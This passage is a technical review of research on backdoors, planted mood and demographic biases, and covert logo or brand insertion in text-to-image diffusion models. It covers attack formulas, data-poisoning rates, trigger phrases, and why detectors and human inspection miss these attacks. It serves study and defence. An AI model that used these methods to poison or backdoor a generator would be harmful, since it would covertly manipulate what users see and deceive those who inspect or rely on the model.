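In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied personalization, chose targets that have no single visual form. They tested mainly a negative or positive mood. Somebody who suspects a backdoor can easily look for a red tie or a top hat, but a negative mood may appear as a frown, a closed posture or a gloomy background, depending on the scene.

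Their method leaves the text encoder and the denoising network unchanged and puts a small module between them. Let τ(yᵢ) be the encoding of a neutral sentence and τ(yᵢ*) the encoding of the same sentence in a negative version. The average difference gives a direction:

d = average over i of [τ(yᵢ*) − τ(yᵢ)]

Adding d to the encoding of any prompt already makes most pictures more negative, so a single list of numbers can carry many different signs of a bad mood. Because the same addition is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others, the module adjusts it:

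τ̂(y) = τ(y) + m(y) ⊙ d

Here m(y) is a set of weights that the module computes from the prompt, and ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by the corresponding number in d. The module learns weights that bring the shift for each neutral sentence close to the shift its negative version would have produced.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 captions about people. A vision-language model compared each altered picture with the clean model's picture for the same caption:

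| Picture compared with the original | More negative | More positive | Same | CLIP score with the prompt | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 14.4% | 6.7% | 78.9% | 0.363 | 1.00 |
| Negative words added to the prompt | 89.1% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.346 | 0.74 |
| Direction d added unadjusted | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% | 0.360 | 0.81 |
| Direction d adjusted by the module | 80.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 0.364 | 0.88 |

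The adjustment lowers success by two points and keeps the pictures closer to the originals. The similarity of 1.00 in the first row suggests that the judge was comparing identical pictures, yet it still rated one of them more negative 14.4% of the time. That is a sizeable error rate for judging subtle changes, but much too small to explain the 80.2%. Unlike Naseh's bias rates, the 80.2% is the share of pictures that became more negative by any amount, so a smile that turned into a neutral expression would count.

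The module learned from sentences about people, but it also changed pictures of other subjects. For natural scenes, the share the judge rated more negative rose from 8.1% to 89.2%. The attack also worked on other kinds of generator, though less reliably on FLUX-schnell, a flow-matching model. About 65% of that model's pictures became more negative, but the share that became more positive also rose, from 21.2% to 34.4%.

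Huang and colleagues tested what people notice. They showed 24 participants 20 pairs of pictures each, with the original and altered versions in random order. When asked which picture was more likely to contain a planted bias, participants chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. When asked which was more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. People could see the change in mood when they had both pictures, but they didn't take it as a sign of tampering. When the attack simply added negative words to the prompt, they chose the altered picture as suspicious 57.5% of the time.

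The study is better evidence of stealth than CLIPScore, but it has limits. A normal user never sees the original picture, which makes the attack harder to notice than in the study. But someone who uses the model often sees many of its pictures, and might start to wonder why everyone in them looks unhappy. The study doesn't cover that case or measure whether the pictures influenced anyone's views.

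The module affects every prompt, so the attack has no trigger of the kind the other backdoors use. Huang and colleagues imagine a service that switches the module on only for certain users, for instance by network address. The user's identity would then replace the trigger, and a tester outside the target group would find a clean model. The attacker must either have access inside the service or persuade people to download the altered system. Someone who inspects the downloaded software could find the module, because it is an extra component rather than a change to millions of existing weights.

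Two earlier methods for reducing bias hardly affected the attack. The rate at which pictures came out more negative fell from 80.2% to 78.2% with one and 79.6% with the other, and the second also ruined the match between picture and prompt. Both methods correct the effect of particular words, while this attack shifts the encoding of the whole sentence.

### Adjusting how strong the bias is

Once a bias is a direction in the encoder's output, an attacker can vary how far to move along it. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining*, had explored this a year earlier with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They averaged the encodings of many prompts about dogs and many about cats, and shifted a prompt's encoding along the line between the averages:

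e′ = e + S · (c_cat − c_dog)

where e is the prompt's encoding, c_dog and c_cat are the two averages, and S is the severity. With S = 0, a classifier saw a cat in 4% of the images for dog prompts. With S = 1 it saw one in 44%, and with S = 2 in 92%. At around S = 1 the pictures were roughly half dog and half cat, which is hard to achieve by describing such an animal in words.

To turn this into a backdoor, Vice and colleagues made S depend on a word in the prompt. They chose words with little meaning of their own ("photo", "picture", "image" and "view") and gave each a different severity. The shift in this version points from the prompt's own encoding to the target's average:

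e′ = e + S · (c_target − e)

The table gives the share of images that a classifier assigned to the target:

| Severity | Dog to cat | Bird to plane | Horse to deer | Car to truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trigger) | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 14.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 0.75 | 84.8% | 92.9% | 24.9% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 99.9% |

The severity setting determines how far the encoding moves, but it gives the attacker only rough control over how many pictures show the target. For dogs, increasing the setting from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the success rate from 5% to 85%. An attacker who wanted a bias rate of 60%, high enough to matter and low enough to escape notice, would have to find a narrow range of settings, which differs from one pair of objects to another.

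The formula also explains the perfect scores. When S = 1, e cancels out and leaves only c_target, so the denoising network receives an average description of a cat and nothing from the user's prompt. A user who asked for a dog with an umbrella would lose the umbrella as well as the dog. The attack is therefore closer to replacing the prompt than to filling in what it leaves open.

The measured rate depends on the judge here too. The classifier could only choose between the original object and the target. When Vice and colleagues used a captioning model and checked whether the caption named the target, the rate at S = 1 fell from 100% to 40% for planes and from 90% to 40% for deer. The paper's text gives the trigger "image" a severity of 0.75 and "picture" a severity of 1, but its results table reverses them. All four trigger words are common in prompts, so ordinary users would often set off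 this backdoor.

### Using the same shift to balance outputs

Vice and colleagues also used their shifts to make a model's pictures of people more balanced. For the prompt "a picture of a person", they generated 100 images and had a classifier sort them by age, sex and race. Of the people the clean model generated, 90% were classified as young and 10% as old. After a shift towards "old", the split was 53% to 47%.

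The shift to correct the age imbalance also reduced the share of white people from 23% to 15%, so the researchers made another shift to restore it. The final racial proportions were 24% white, 37% Black and 39% Asian, within a point of where they had started. The age imbalance was gone, but the sexes, which had been equal, were now 45% male and 55% female.

These results apply to one prompt, and Vice and colleagues chose the settings by looking at the same kind of images they used to report the outcome. In an earlier run of 20 images, 75% of the people the clean model generated were female, compared with 50% in the run of 100, so the two runs needed different settings to balance them. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may also be skewed.

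### Planted bias and learned bias

An image generator also learns skews from ordinary data, with no attacker involved. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 80% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of detainees showed dark-skinned people, although people of colour made up less than half of the US prison population. Cai and colleagues call such skews natural biases, as opposed to the backdoor biases that somebody plants on purpose. They define both by the same formula:

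Bias(c, a) = P(a | c) − P_desired(a | c)

Here c is a concept in the prompt, a is a feature of the picture, and P(a | c) is how often the feature appears with that concept. P_desired is the rate the model ought to have, which somebody has to decide. Comparing the model with a clean one avoids that decision and separates the two kinds of bias. But someone who has only the backdoored age model sees an old person in 68.8% of images and can't tell how much of that is deliberate.

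A jump in the target's rate when two words appear together is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove an attack. In the backdoored model, "doctor" and "reading" each produced the target in about a third of images, and the two together produced it in four-fifths. In the clean model, the rate for both words was barely higher than for "doctor" alone. But such jumps also occur naturally. In clean SDXL, "Chinese" produced an old person in 32.1% of images, "eating" in 23.1%, and the two together in 43.9%.

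An attacker can exploit this by strengthening an existing skew. Current tests of defences mostly use more conspicuous targets, such as a dentist with a bandana. Cai and colleagues excluded some pairings, such as farmers with cowboy hats, from their removal benchmark because those pairings match reality. A backdoor that put more farmers in cowboy hats would probably be harder to recognise as deliberate than any they tested.

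Researchers also plant biases to test their bias measures. The person who plants a bias knows its trigger and target, whereas nobody knows exactly which biases a model has learned. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* uses backdoors as controlled experiments for this purpose. A measure that works on planted biases may not work on learned ones, which are often weaker and spread over many related words.

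A planted bias can also push in any direction. Naseh and colleagues made dark-skinned doctors more common, while *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a backdoor that consistently produces white male doctors where the clean model shows a variety. Naseh and colleagues note that their method could also make a model's pictures of certain professions more representative. A company could use such a shift to balance its outputs openly or to promote something covertly. Outsiders with enough pictures can measure the shift, but they would need the company's records to learn its purpose.

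## Brand placement in generated images, 2023 to 2025

Advertisers have a reason to want a covert bias in an image generator. In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) imagine a fast-food chain that pays a technology company to show the chain's branding whenever a prompt contains the word "burger". The technology company keeps the branding subtle to avoid a backlash. Its customers trigger the backdoor themselves when they ask for a burger, and the image still shows one.

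*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger. The models put a logo into pictures of all kinds because the same logo recurred in their training images. The attacker has to supply a great many training images, but doesn't need control of the software or the weights, as BAGM's attacker does.

### Three places to add a brand

BAGM's triggers are "burger", "coffee" and "drink", and its targets are McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. Vice and colleagues tested it on three publicly available generators, Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd IF and Kandinsky. They describe three levels of attack, each of which alters a different part of the system. An ordinary picture can be written as G(τ(x)), where x is the tokenized prompt, τ the text encoder and G the network that generates the image.

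The surface attack, which produces G(τ(x̂)), adds a rule to the tokenizer, the component that splits a prompt into tokens. When the trigger's token appears, the rule inserts the brand's token next to it or in its place, much as if the user had typed the brand name. The networks don't change. Vice and colleagues acknowledge that an expert could easily find such a rule, but think most people would miss it in a large software package.

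In the shallow attack, G(τ̂(x)), the attacker retrains the text encoder on branded product photographs so that its output for "burger" leads to pictures of a McDonald's burger. In the deep attack, Ĝ(τ(x)), the attacker instead retrains the denoising network to draw a branded burger from the unchanged encoding of "burger". For both attacks, the team collected 1,376 photographs that clearly show one of the three brands.

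### More than five times as many brands?

Vice and colleagues generated about 21,000 images, using everyday captions from MS-COCO as prompts. A CLIP classifier labeled each image as showing the brand, the product without the brand, or neither. A second model wrote a caption for each image, and they counted how often the caption named the brand.

| Model | Attack | Classifier finds the brand | Ratio to clean model | Caption names the brand |
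|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Surface | 47.2% | 2.3 (probably 3.3) | 11.8% |
| Stable Diffusion | Shallow | 87.9% | 6.2 | 39.4% |
| Stable Diffusion | Deep | 75.7% | 5.3 | 25.0% |
| Kandinsky | Surface | 69.8% | 4.2 | 20.5% |
| Kandinsky | Shallow | 68.7% | 4.1 | 25.1% |
| Kandinsky | Deep | 59.8% | 3.6 | 29.0% |
| DeepFloyd IF | Surface | 87.5% | 4.0 | 34.3% |
| DeepFloyd IF | Shallow | 71.4% | 3.3 | 17.1% |
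| DeepFloyd IF | Deep | 66.8% | 3.0 | 7.8% |

The abstract claims that the backdoors make the brands more than five times as common, and *BAGM* (2024), the journal version, repeats the claim. Only two of the nine attacks had an effect that large, both on Stable Diffusion. The ratio of 2.3 printed for the surface attack also seems to be wrong. The shallow and deep results imply that clean Stable Diffusion showed the brand in 14.3% of images, which would make the ratio 3.3. The printed figure is probably the increase divided by the clean rate.

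The ratios also depend on the clean rates, which work out to about 17% for Kandinsky and 22% for DeepFloyd IF. The surface attack on DeepFloyd IF had almost the same success rate as the shallow attack on Stable Diffusion, but its ratio is much lower because the clean DeepFloyd IF model scored higher than the clean Stable Diffusion model.

The classifier and the captions give very different success rates. A caption may describe a Starbucks cup as "a cup of coffee", so the captions probably miss many brands. The classifier could overcount brands by labeling a plain burger as McDonald's. However, some of the brands it found in clean models' images may actually be there. *CIDER* (2025) reports that leading image generators often show well-known brands in response to generic prompts.

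Two of BAGM's other measures concern side effects. On prompts without a trigger, the classifier's average probability that an image matched its prompt changed by at most 0.041. On prompts with a trigger, Vice and colleagues measured the share of images in which the classifier found either the brand or the plain product. For Stable Diffusion, this share rose from about 75% to 95% with the shallow attack. They take the high share as evidence that the backdoored model still draws what the user asked for, but the increase may mean that the product has become more prominent. If someone asks for friends at a table with drinks and gets a close-up of a Coca-Cola bottle, the picture still counts as a success.

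(The fifth measure, the average probability that the classifier assigned to the brand, rose in line with the success rate.)

The surface attack's results also suggest that an advertiser may need to do little retraining. A model can draw a brand from its name only if it has already learned the brand, as DeepFloyd IF evidently had. Newer models may have learned brands better. In *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025), on prompts that described brand features, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.73 to 0.75 for the presence of brands, compared with 0.62 for SDXL and 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A service could therefore promote a famous brand by rewriting its users' prompts, without retraining the model. *BrandFusion* (2026) proposes this as a feature of text-to-video generators, using language models to fit a brand into each user's scene.

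### Learning a logo that no caption mentions

Rewriting the prompt cannot add a logo that the model is unable to draw. Jang and colleagues used such logos, eight invented and six real ones that SDXL could not generate. They found that a model reproduces visual patterns that recur in its training images, even if no prompt mentions them.

The training loss explains why. Estimating the noise in a picture is easier for a network that can predict what the picture contains. If the captions named the logo, the network could learn to expect it only when the name appeared. Without the name, the network has no way to tell from a caption which pictures contain the logo. Suppose a share s of the training images contain it and the captions give no clue. Then, for every prompt y,

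P(logo | y) = s

and a model that matched its training data perfectly would put the logo in a share s of its pictures, whatever the prompt. The scenes around the logo vary, but the logo stays much the same, so its effects on the weights add up.

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on two collections. One was a set of images made with Midjourney, a commercial generator, and stands for the large, high-quality sets that people use to make a model follow prompts better. The other was a set of tarot cards, used to teach a model an artistic style. They then generated 100 images from varied new prompts and had a detector look for the logo. The rates without a trigger are averages over the eight invented logos:

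| Share of training images altered | No trigger: Midjourney set | No trigger: tarot set | Trigger "4K, high quality": Midjourney set | Trigger "backpack": Midjourney set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | – | – |

Without a trigger, the logo appeared only 40% to 57% as often in the generated pictures as in the training images. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a small square appeared more often in generated pictures of garbage trucks than in the training images with that caption. A logo that changes size, position and style from picture to picture is probably harder to learn than a fixed square. The detector may also have missed some logos. People and GPT-4o confirmed the logo's presence in images the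 detector had flagged, but they did not check the images it had not flagged. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can overlook highly stylised logos and sometimes report one that isn't there.

The added logos hardly affected how well the models did the job they were trained for. With the Midjourney set, the CLIP score was 0.313, compared with 0.314 after training on the original images. With the tarot set, a measure of similarity to the intended style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

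The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. With every training image altered, the logo appeared in 27.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures and 23.9% of FLUX's after training on the Midjourney set, and in 44.9% and 33.9%, respectively, after training on the tarot set. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly, because they differ in architecture and resolution. FLUX uses flow matching, but it also learns to reproduce the distribution of its training images, so the argument about recurring patterns applies to it too.

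The Silent Branding approach did much worse in a later test on FLUX. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, a study of almost invisible logos. It produced logos for only two of six designs, Apple and McDonald's, and all of them were visible. Sun and colleagues suspect that FLUX sometimes draws these two common logos anyway. The test doesn't contradict the results of Jang and colleagues, who used visible logos, but it suggests that the network needs a reasonably clear pattern to learn from.

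### With a trigger, far fewer images

When Jang and colleagues added a trigger, altering 5% of the images had about the same effect as altering all of them without a trigger. This makes sense if the trigger words appear only in the captions of altered images, because every training image with those words then contains the logo, just as every image does when the whole set is altered. The other 95% of the images have little effect on what the model learns to associate with the trigger words. When only 1% of the images were altered, the logo rarely appeared, perhaps because the model had seen too few examples.

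People often add "4K, high quality" to prompts in the hope of better pictures. An attacker who chose this phrase as the trigger could reach many users by altering a fairly small share of the data, although people who leave it out would not be affected in the same way. The "backpack" attack puts the logo only in pictures of backpacks. Like BAGM, it is meant to make a common product word produce a brand, but the attacker needs only to alter data.

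The versions with triggers are backdoors in the usual sense. Without a trigger, Silent Branding changes the distribution of images for every prompt, so there are no prompts on which the model should match a clean one. This version therefore does not fit the definition, and "planted bias" describes it better, although Jang and colleagues call it a backdoor attack.

To find one of Naseh and colleagues' two-word backdoors, a tester may have to search through a million pairs of words. With Silent Branding, any prompt can produce the logo. Even the SDXL model trained on the Midjourney set with 25% of the images altered would show it about five times in 50 pictures. But the tester doesn't know what to look for, and an unfamiliar logo on a mug or a wall may look like ordinary decoration. BAGM's brands are easier to recognise because they are famous, but a tester who never uses "burger", "coffee"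 or "drink" in a prompt won't see them.

### Who can alter a quarter of the images

Jang and colleagues tested the trigger-free attack only with at least 25% of the training images altered. If the logo still appeared about half as often as in the training data, altering 0.2% of the images would put it in one generated picture in a thousand. The two-word backdoors still had a measurable effect at 0.2%, probably because, like Nightshade, they compete with few clean images, while a logo without a trigger competes with every clean image in the collection.

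The trigger-free attack is therefore impractical for an outsider who posts pictures on the web and hopes that a large developer collects them. It is much more practical for someone who publishes a dataset for fine-tuning, because that person can alter every image in it. Users who want to teach a model the style of tarot cards, for example, may well download a ready-made dataset. Mixing that dataset with images from other sources would weaken the attack.

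A logo can also travel further through the pictures that a poisoned model generates. If users share them, other people may train new models on them without knowing where they came from. Jang and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning a second model on the first model's outputs:

| Trial | First model's pictures with the logo | Second model's pictures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43% |
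| 2 | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 18% | 7% |

In the first three trials, the second model produced the logo at more than four-fifths of the first model's rate, which is higher than the earlier results would suggest. With half of the Midjourney set altered, the logo appeared in only 25.6% of pictures, but in the first trial the first model produced it in 51% of pictures and the second in 43%. The second model's training images may have been mostly ones that contained the logo, or a logo may be easier to learn from generated pictures than from altered ones. The second model also learned entirely from a poisoned model's pictures. On the web, these would be mixed with many others, so the rate would probably fall much faster from one model to the next.

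### Inspecting images as a set

A developer might have people or software check a collection of images before training on it. Jang and colleagues showed participants 25 altered images with the same logo and 25 originals, and asked whether each was suitable for training. Participants could also mark an image as manipulated. They rejected between 0.5% and 1.5% of the images, whether altered or not. GPT-4o rejected slightly more images, but it also rejected altered ones about as often as originals. Both the participants and GPT-4o readily detected logos that the researchers had pasted on at random.

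The participants saw the same logo 25 times and still approved nearly every image. They may not have noticed it, or they may have seen nothing wrong with it, since they were asked about each image separately and a single picture of a bag with a logo is normal. Checking whether images match their captions has the same weakness. Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Pulling the Strings?* that images containing advertisements don't disrupt the match between image and text.

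Jang and colleagues propose inspecting images as a set. When they gave GPT-4o several images together and asked about the whole set, it could pick out the repeated logo. Once it had found the logo in one image, it consistently recognised it in later ones. They support this with examples but give no error rates. They also note that processing many images at once with GPT-4o takes a lot of computing, and they leave a more efficient method to later work.

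This defence is more promising against the trigger-free attack because that attack needs a large share of altered images. If a quarter of the images contain the logo, a random group of ten has a 76% chance of including at least two copies. With 5% altered, as in the attacks with a trigger, the chance falls to about 9%, and with 1% it is only 0.4%. Grouping images by the words in their captions would help at these lower shares, because it would put the backpacks with the logo in the same group.

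## Backdoors in flow-matching and multi-encoder models, 2024 to 2026

Most of the experiments described so far used Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL. The denoising network in these models is a U-Net, which estimates noise and takes in the prompt through cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching instead, and their denoising network is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Stable Diffusion 3 also has three text encoders, while Stable Diffusion 1 has one. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading image generators now use the same kind of transformer as Stable Diffusion 3. Results from the older models may not hold for these newer ones.

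### A second straight path

BadDiffusion needed an extra term in its loss to give a model a second route from noise to picture, and TrojDiff needed a modified sampler. TrojFlow, which Qi and Xu published in December 2024, needs neither. Flow matching can learn paths between any two distributions, so the starting points don't have to be ordinary noise. The attacker can add paths that start at noise containing the trigger and end at target pictures:

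x′_t = (1 − t)x* + tn

As before, x* is a target picture, and n stands for noise that contains the trigger. The velocity along this path is n − x*, so the attacker adds a second copy of the usual flow-matching loss:

‖v_θ(x′_t, t) − (n − x*)‖²

The software produces a target picture by following the learned velocity from n, just as it does from ordinary noise. The network rarely confuses the two kinds of path, probably because the trigger is strongest at the start, where the network sets the path's direction.

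Qi and Xu tested this on CIFAR-10 with TrojDiff's two triggers and horses as the target. The model produced a horse 94.1% of the time when they mixed a Hello Kitty picture into the noise, and 91.6% of the time with a white square. FID without the trigger rose from 4.19 to 4.66 and 4.54, respectively. The share of pictures made without the trigger that resembled real ones fell from 89.1% to 82.8% and 81.3%, but this could be chance. All such shares in the paper are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they come from only 64 pictures. If so, the difference is four or five pictures.

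Qi and Xu also compared how quickly the two methods teach a model the Hello Kitty backdoor:

| Training steps | TrojDiff: horses | TrojFlow: horses |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0% | 75.6% |
| 30,000 | – | 93.9% |
| 40,000 | – | 94.1% |
| 50,000 | 85.9% | 93.6% |
| 100,000 | 90.1% | 92.7% |

TrojFlow was clearly faster, although the TrojDiff figures come from the original TrojDiff paper, not a side-by-side test. The final success rates are harder to compare because the two teams used different classifiers. TrojFlow's classifier recognised 99.1% of real horse photographs and TrojDiff's only 90.0%, so the small gap at 100,000 steps isn't evidence that TrojFlow works better once training is complete.

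TrojFlow was less exact when the target was a fixed picture. Its mean squared error was 0.024 with one trigger and one target, and 0.044 with ten triggers and ten targets. TrojDiff's error was 0.00001, so its copies were far closer to the target unless the two teams scaled pixel values very differently.

The pictures in these tests were only 32 pixels wide. Qi and Xu also tried faces at 64 pixels, but they show only example images. The models take no prompt, and the attacker has to supply the starting noise. TrojFlow therefore shows that flow-matching models can carry a backdoor, but it provides little evidence about the risk to someone who types a prompt into Stable Diffusion 3.

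Training with the flow-matching loss already pairs pictures with captions, so altered pairs can change what the model learns, much as they do in older models. A backdoor triggered by the prompt therefore doesn't need a second path that starts from special noise. Outside image generation, *FlowHijack* (2026) reports success rates of up to 100% for backdoors in a flow-matching model that controls robots, with little loss of performance on normal tasks.

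### When three encoders read one prompt

Stable Diffusion 3 passes each prompt through three text encoders, CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL, which together have about 5.6 billion parameters, most of them in T5-XXL. The encoder that Struppek and his co-authors altered in 2022 had 123 million. If an attacker alters only one of the three encoders, its output may represent a cat while the outputs of the other two still represent a dog.

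The clean encoders could outweigh the altered one, but the encoders don't all influence the image equally. The denoising network may rely on one encoder for objects and another for the layout of a scene. Esser and his co-authors also switched encoders off at random while training Stable Diffusion 3, so that the model could run without some of them. The network therefore learned to work from a single encoder's output, but this doesn't establish which encoder it follows when their outputs conflict.

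*Tuning Just Enough* (March 2026) tested the combinations. The researchers altered each encoder separately with Struppek's method, again using a Cyrillic о as the trigger, and then ran Stable Diffusion 3 with different mixtures of altered and clean encoders. They looked for the smallest set that worked about as well as altering all three:

| Target | Smallest set | Success with this set | Success with all three | Success with adapters on the smallest set | Parameters trained with adapters |
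|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt replaced | All three | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| Object replaced | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| Style added | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| Action replaced | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

For objects, altering CLIP-G alone was enough to override the two clean encoders, even though it has only about an eighth of the three encoders' combined parameters. Replacing the whole prompt was harder, with a 70% success rate when both CLIP encoders were altered, presumably because T5-XXL still encoded the scene the user had asked for.

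The action attack turned "pointing" into "holding", "touching" or "kissing". Its success rate stayed at 76% even with every encoder altered, so clean encoders can't have been limiting it. The researchers suggest that the denoising network also determines how people and animals interact in a picture. They list a success rate of zero for the clean model on all four targets. A zero for "touching" would be surprising, since a picture of a boy pointing at a dog could easily show him touching it, so the zeros may have been assumed rather than measured.

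The adapters in the last two columns are a cheaper way to alter an encoder. The attacker leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

Only A and B need training. According to the abstract, they make up less than 0.2% of the three encoders' parameters. That is correct for three of the targets, but the share is just over 0.2% when the target is the whole prompt. FID stayed between 24.3 and 25.0, compared with 24.5 for the clean model, so the adapters did little visible harm to ordinary pictures.

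The tests were fairly easy. The whole-prompt and style attacks were tested on 50 captions, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The object attack used simple prompts such as "a dog on the sofa", and the classifier checked the images for the target object but not for the sofa.

### A different encoder matters in FLUX

FLUX has two text encoders. T5 gives its transformer the individual words of the prompt, while CLIP gives it a single summary of the whole prompt that adjusts how the layers work (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025, *ConceptAttention*). An attacker who wants to replace an object would therefore probably have more success backdooring T5 than CLIP, the reverse of the result for Stable Diffusion 3.

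*TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plants a backdoor by directly editing the weights of a text encoder. According to *Tuning Just Enough*, this attack made FLUX generate a cat instead of a dog by altering T5-XXL alone. The rest of the *TWIST* evaluation focused mainly on older models. *Tuning Just Enough* could not repeat the FLUX test because the *TWIST* software is not public.

*Minimal, Local, and Robust* (2025) describes a method for correcting implicit bias that replaces only the list of numbers representing one word at the input of the text encoders. In FLUX, this means changing just 4,864 numbers. The method is applied openly and isn't a backdoor, but a hidden edit of the same kind could change a feature the prompt leaves unspecified whenever the word appeared.

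### Older attacks on SDXL

*Tuning Just Enough* also repeated some earlier object attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with one target:

| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text encoders (Struppek's method) | 99% | 98% |
| Adapters on the text encoders | 100% | 100% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 46% |
| Personalization | 92% | 6% |

SDXL still uses a U-Net and estimates noise, so neither flow matching nor the transformer can explain why attacks on the denoising network did worse on it. SDXL is larger and has a second encoder, and the older methods may need different settings there. The paper also lists the same number of trained parameters for personalization in both models, although SDXL's U-Net is about three times as large, which raises doubts about how well the test was adapted. Naseh and colleagues successfully planted biases in SDXL through its training data.

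### Text and image in one sequence

A U-Net receives the text encoder's output unchanged at every layer. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX instead put the text tokens and the pieces of the image into one sequence, and each element can draw on every other. Helbling and colleagues write this joint attention as

(o_x, o_p) = softmax(q_xp k_xpᵀ) v_xp

where q_xp, k_xp and v_xp are the queries, keys and values of the image pieces x and the prompt tokens p together. The outputs o_x and o_p update the image and the text before the next layer. (The formula leaves out the scaling by √d.)

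The table of attention weights has four blocks: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. The image-to-text block shows how much each part of the image uses each word, and *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) treats this block as equivalent to the cross-attention in older models. So researchers can still map where a word such as "dog" affects the picture, as Zhai and colleagues did for their triggers.

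However, the meaning of such a map changes from layer to layer, because by the middle of the network the vector for "dog" also contains information from the other words and from the unfinished picture. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests that the text vectors come to hold cues about what the image already contains.

EvilEdit is difficult to apply to models with joint attention because its algebra requires one fixed encoding for the trigger and one for the target. A U-Net provides these because every layer receives the same text encoding. In joint attention, the encodings in later layers depend on the rest of the prompt, the starting noise and the time step, so no single pair of vectors describes the swap in all cases. An approximate edit might still work, but there appears to be no published test on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.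 BadT2I compares only the denoising network's final estimates, so it doesn't depend on how the text enters the network.

Joint attention also lets a model take new kinds of input. FLUX.1 Kontext, a version of FLUX that can edit pictures, adds the pieces of a reference image to the same sequence, as *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes. In principle, the trigger could then be in a picture the user uploads, as it was in the image-repair model that Chou and colleagues backdoored.

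### Detectors lose accuracy

If a backdoor leaves different traces in a transformer, a detector designed for U-Nets may miss it. Two studies from 2026 tested this. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) planted BadT2I in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, used Struppek's encoder attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5. (The second team is not the one behind *TWIST*.) Both proposed a detector of their own and compared it with existing ones. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly as triggered or ordinary, where guessing would score about 50%:

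| Attack | Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium or 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | NaviT2I | 88.7% | 51.0% |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | *Backdoor Sentinel*'s own | 93.6% | 76.7% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | NaviT2I | 73.8% | 51.4% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | *Backdoor Sentinel*'s own | 92.3% | 85.4% |
| Altered text encoder | UFID | 62.0% | 42.2% |
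| Altered text encoder | NaviT2I | 88.0% | 83.8% |
| Altered text encoder | Li and colleagues' own | 98.2% | 91.2% |

Every detector did worse on the newer model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. NaviT2I masks parts of the prompt and measures how the network's internal activity changes in the first generation step. Against BadT2I, it scored 90.0% and 80.2% on SDXL but was no better than guessing on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so model size probably doesn't fully explain the drop. It did much better against the altered encoder, possibly because an altered encoder changes the description that reaches the network from the first step, whereas BadT2I changes only how the network responds to that description.

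UFID generates several pictures for a prompt and checks how similar they are, without looking inside the model. It also fell below 50%, so the new architecture can affect even a detector that examines only the pictures.

*Backdoor Sentinel*'s detector compares the noise estimates from successive steps on older models, but to work on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium it had to compare the unfinished images instead. Li and colleagues report similar results on PixArt-α. That model is a transformer, but it uses separate cross-attention, so the results don't test the detector on joint attention.

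### The models researchers still use

Much of the newest work still uses older models. *TokenScanner* (September 2026), a detection study, covers 15 versions of ten attacks, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 or DreamShaper 8, which is fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (April 2026) detects backdoors by changing the strength of cross-attention. Lin and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.5 when they examined the internals of backdoored text-to-image models for their benchmark.

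Using the same older models makes methods easier to compare, and attacking Stable Diffusion 3 takes more computing power. *Backdoor Sentinel* tested only BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 3 because the other attacks were incompatible with it and training resources were limited. But a detector that scores 99% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may rely on behaviour that Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't show.

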